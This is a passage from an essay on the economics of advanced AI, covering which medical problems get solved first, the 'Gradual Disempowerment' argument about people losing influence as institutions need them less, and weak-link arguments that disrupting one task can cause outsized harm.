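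If AI makes finding a cure almost free, the second disease becomes profitable to cure, because the total cost of $150 million is less than the $200 million that patients can pay. Cheap problem-solving can therefore help the poor a great deal, even if nobody intends it to. But if the company has enough compute or trial staff for only one project at a time, it will choose the first disease, which brings a profit of $850 million, over the second, which brings $50 million. People with the second disease then have to wait until the company has finished every more profitable project.

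How long the poor wait for solutions to their medical problems depends on whether AI solves problems one at a time or many at once. OpenAI's October batch of mathematical results took so little compute per problem that the company hardly had to choose which problems to work on. If most medical problems were like that, the poor would have little reason to fear a long wait for compute. They might still have to wait for laboratories and clinical trials, which AI can't copy as easily as software.

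Small groups have a different problem, which more money wouldn't solve. A very rare disease, for example, has too few patients for a normal trial and too few cases for an AI to learn much from.

Governments can change the order in which problems get solved by paying for results that the market would leave until later. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumonia vaccines for poor countries, which gave companies a reason to supply them. The same method could work for problems that AI solves. The Leiden group instead wants governments to fund public computing and research laboratories that are independent of industry. This would let more people choose what to work on, though politicians may put their own voters' problems first.

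### When institutions stop needing people

Workers have influence partly because they can refuse to work. A hospital whose nurses go on strike has to negotiate with them, and a government that depends on income tax has good reasons to keep its people healthy, educated and employed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose this influence even if no AI tried to seize power.

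"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that states, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. As AI takes over more of the work, they need people less. A company that waits for human managers to approve each decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, so competition pushes people out even where nobody wants it to. The losses can also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers can use their profits to influence the law in ways that make it harder for workers to regain their position.

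The argument about wages also applies to politics. Sharing the income from machines would keep people out of poverty, but they would depend on others continuing to share it. Governments that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, because many of them need little tax from their citizens and give them little say. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

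Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that people without jobs automatically lose power. In rich countries they do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political influence. They vote, own property and have laws to protect them, and everyone could have the same after full automation. The example is less reassuring about the distant future, because pensioners live in societies where other people still work as judges, soldiers and police officers, and can refuse unjust orders. Soldiers and police do much physical work, which AI may take over late, so their ability to refuse could protect people for longer than most office jobs last.

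Another objection is that people would see the danger and use AI to avoid it. If AI systems reliably do what their users ask, a citizen could have an adviser that explains new laws, spots corruption and helps to organise opposition. That would help, but knowing about the danger may not be enough to avoid it. A company that kept people in charge while its competitors didn't could still go out of business, so it would need laws that required every company to do the same.

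People may also object while they still have most of their influence. Among the workers in Jacobs's survey who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who valued work for more than its pay showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system is "rigged". Such anger could lead to sensible laws or bad ones, but it makes it seem less likely that people would slowly lose power without resisting. Kulveit and colleagues give no date or level of automation at which people would have lost control, so their argument is hard to test. It is more useful as a reason to protect voting, courts and ownership while doing so is still fairly easy.

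### Weak links and harm

The tasks left to people limit the benefits of AI, but they may not limit the harms. Jones makes this point about the weak links that limit growth. If the economy needs every link in a chain, improving one link does little good, while damaging one can do enormous harm.

In the ten-task economy from earlier, disrupting one task can lower output far more than improving it can raise output. With σ at 0.3 and the other nine tasks unchanged, making one task infinitely productive raises total output by only 5%. Cutting the amount of that task by half lowers output by about 14%, and cutting it by 90% lowers output by 74%. In a hospital, a perfect laboratory computer saves a little time on each patient. If somebody disables that computer, doctors may be unable to treat sepsis properly, however good the nurses and drugs are.

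If AI learns to solve problems one at a time, people could face some of the largest risks long before they receive the largest gains, because the first few tasks it masters might be enough to cause serious damage. Jones gives the example of an AI that is far better than people at software engineering. It might add little to GDP by itself, but a criminal could use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

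Weak links also limit criminals. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills as well as instructions, so an AI that only provides the instructions may not be enough. Attacks on software have fewer such requirements, which makes them a more immediate concern. Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws first, but they have to fix nearly all of them because an attacker needs only one.

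The weak-link formula also suggests that losing an essential task does much more harm than improving it does good, so a hospital may do better to keep a backup way of running its laboratory than to make the main one slightly faster. Spare capacity looks like waste in an ordinary year, so competition tends to remove it, and regulators may have to require it for hospitals, banks and power grids.
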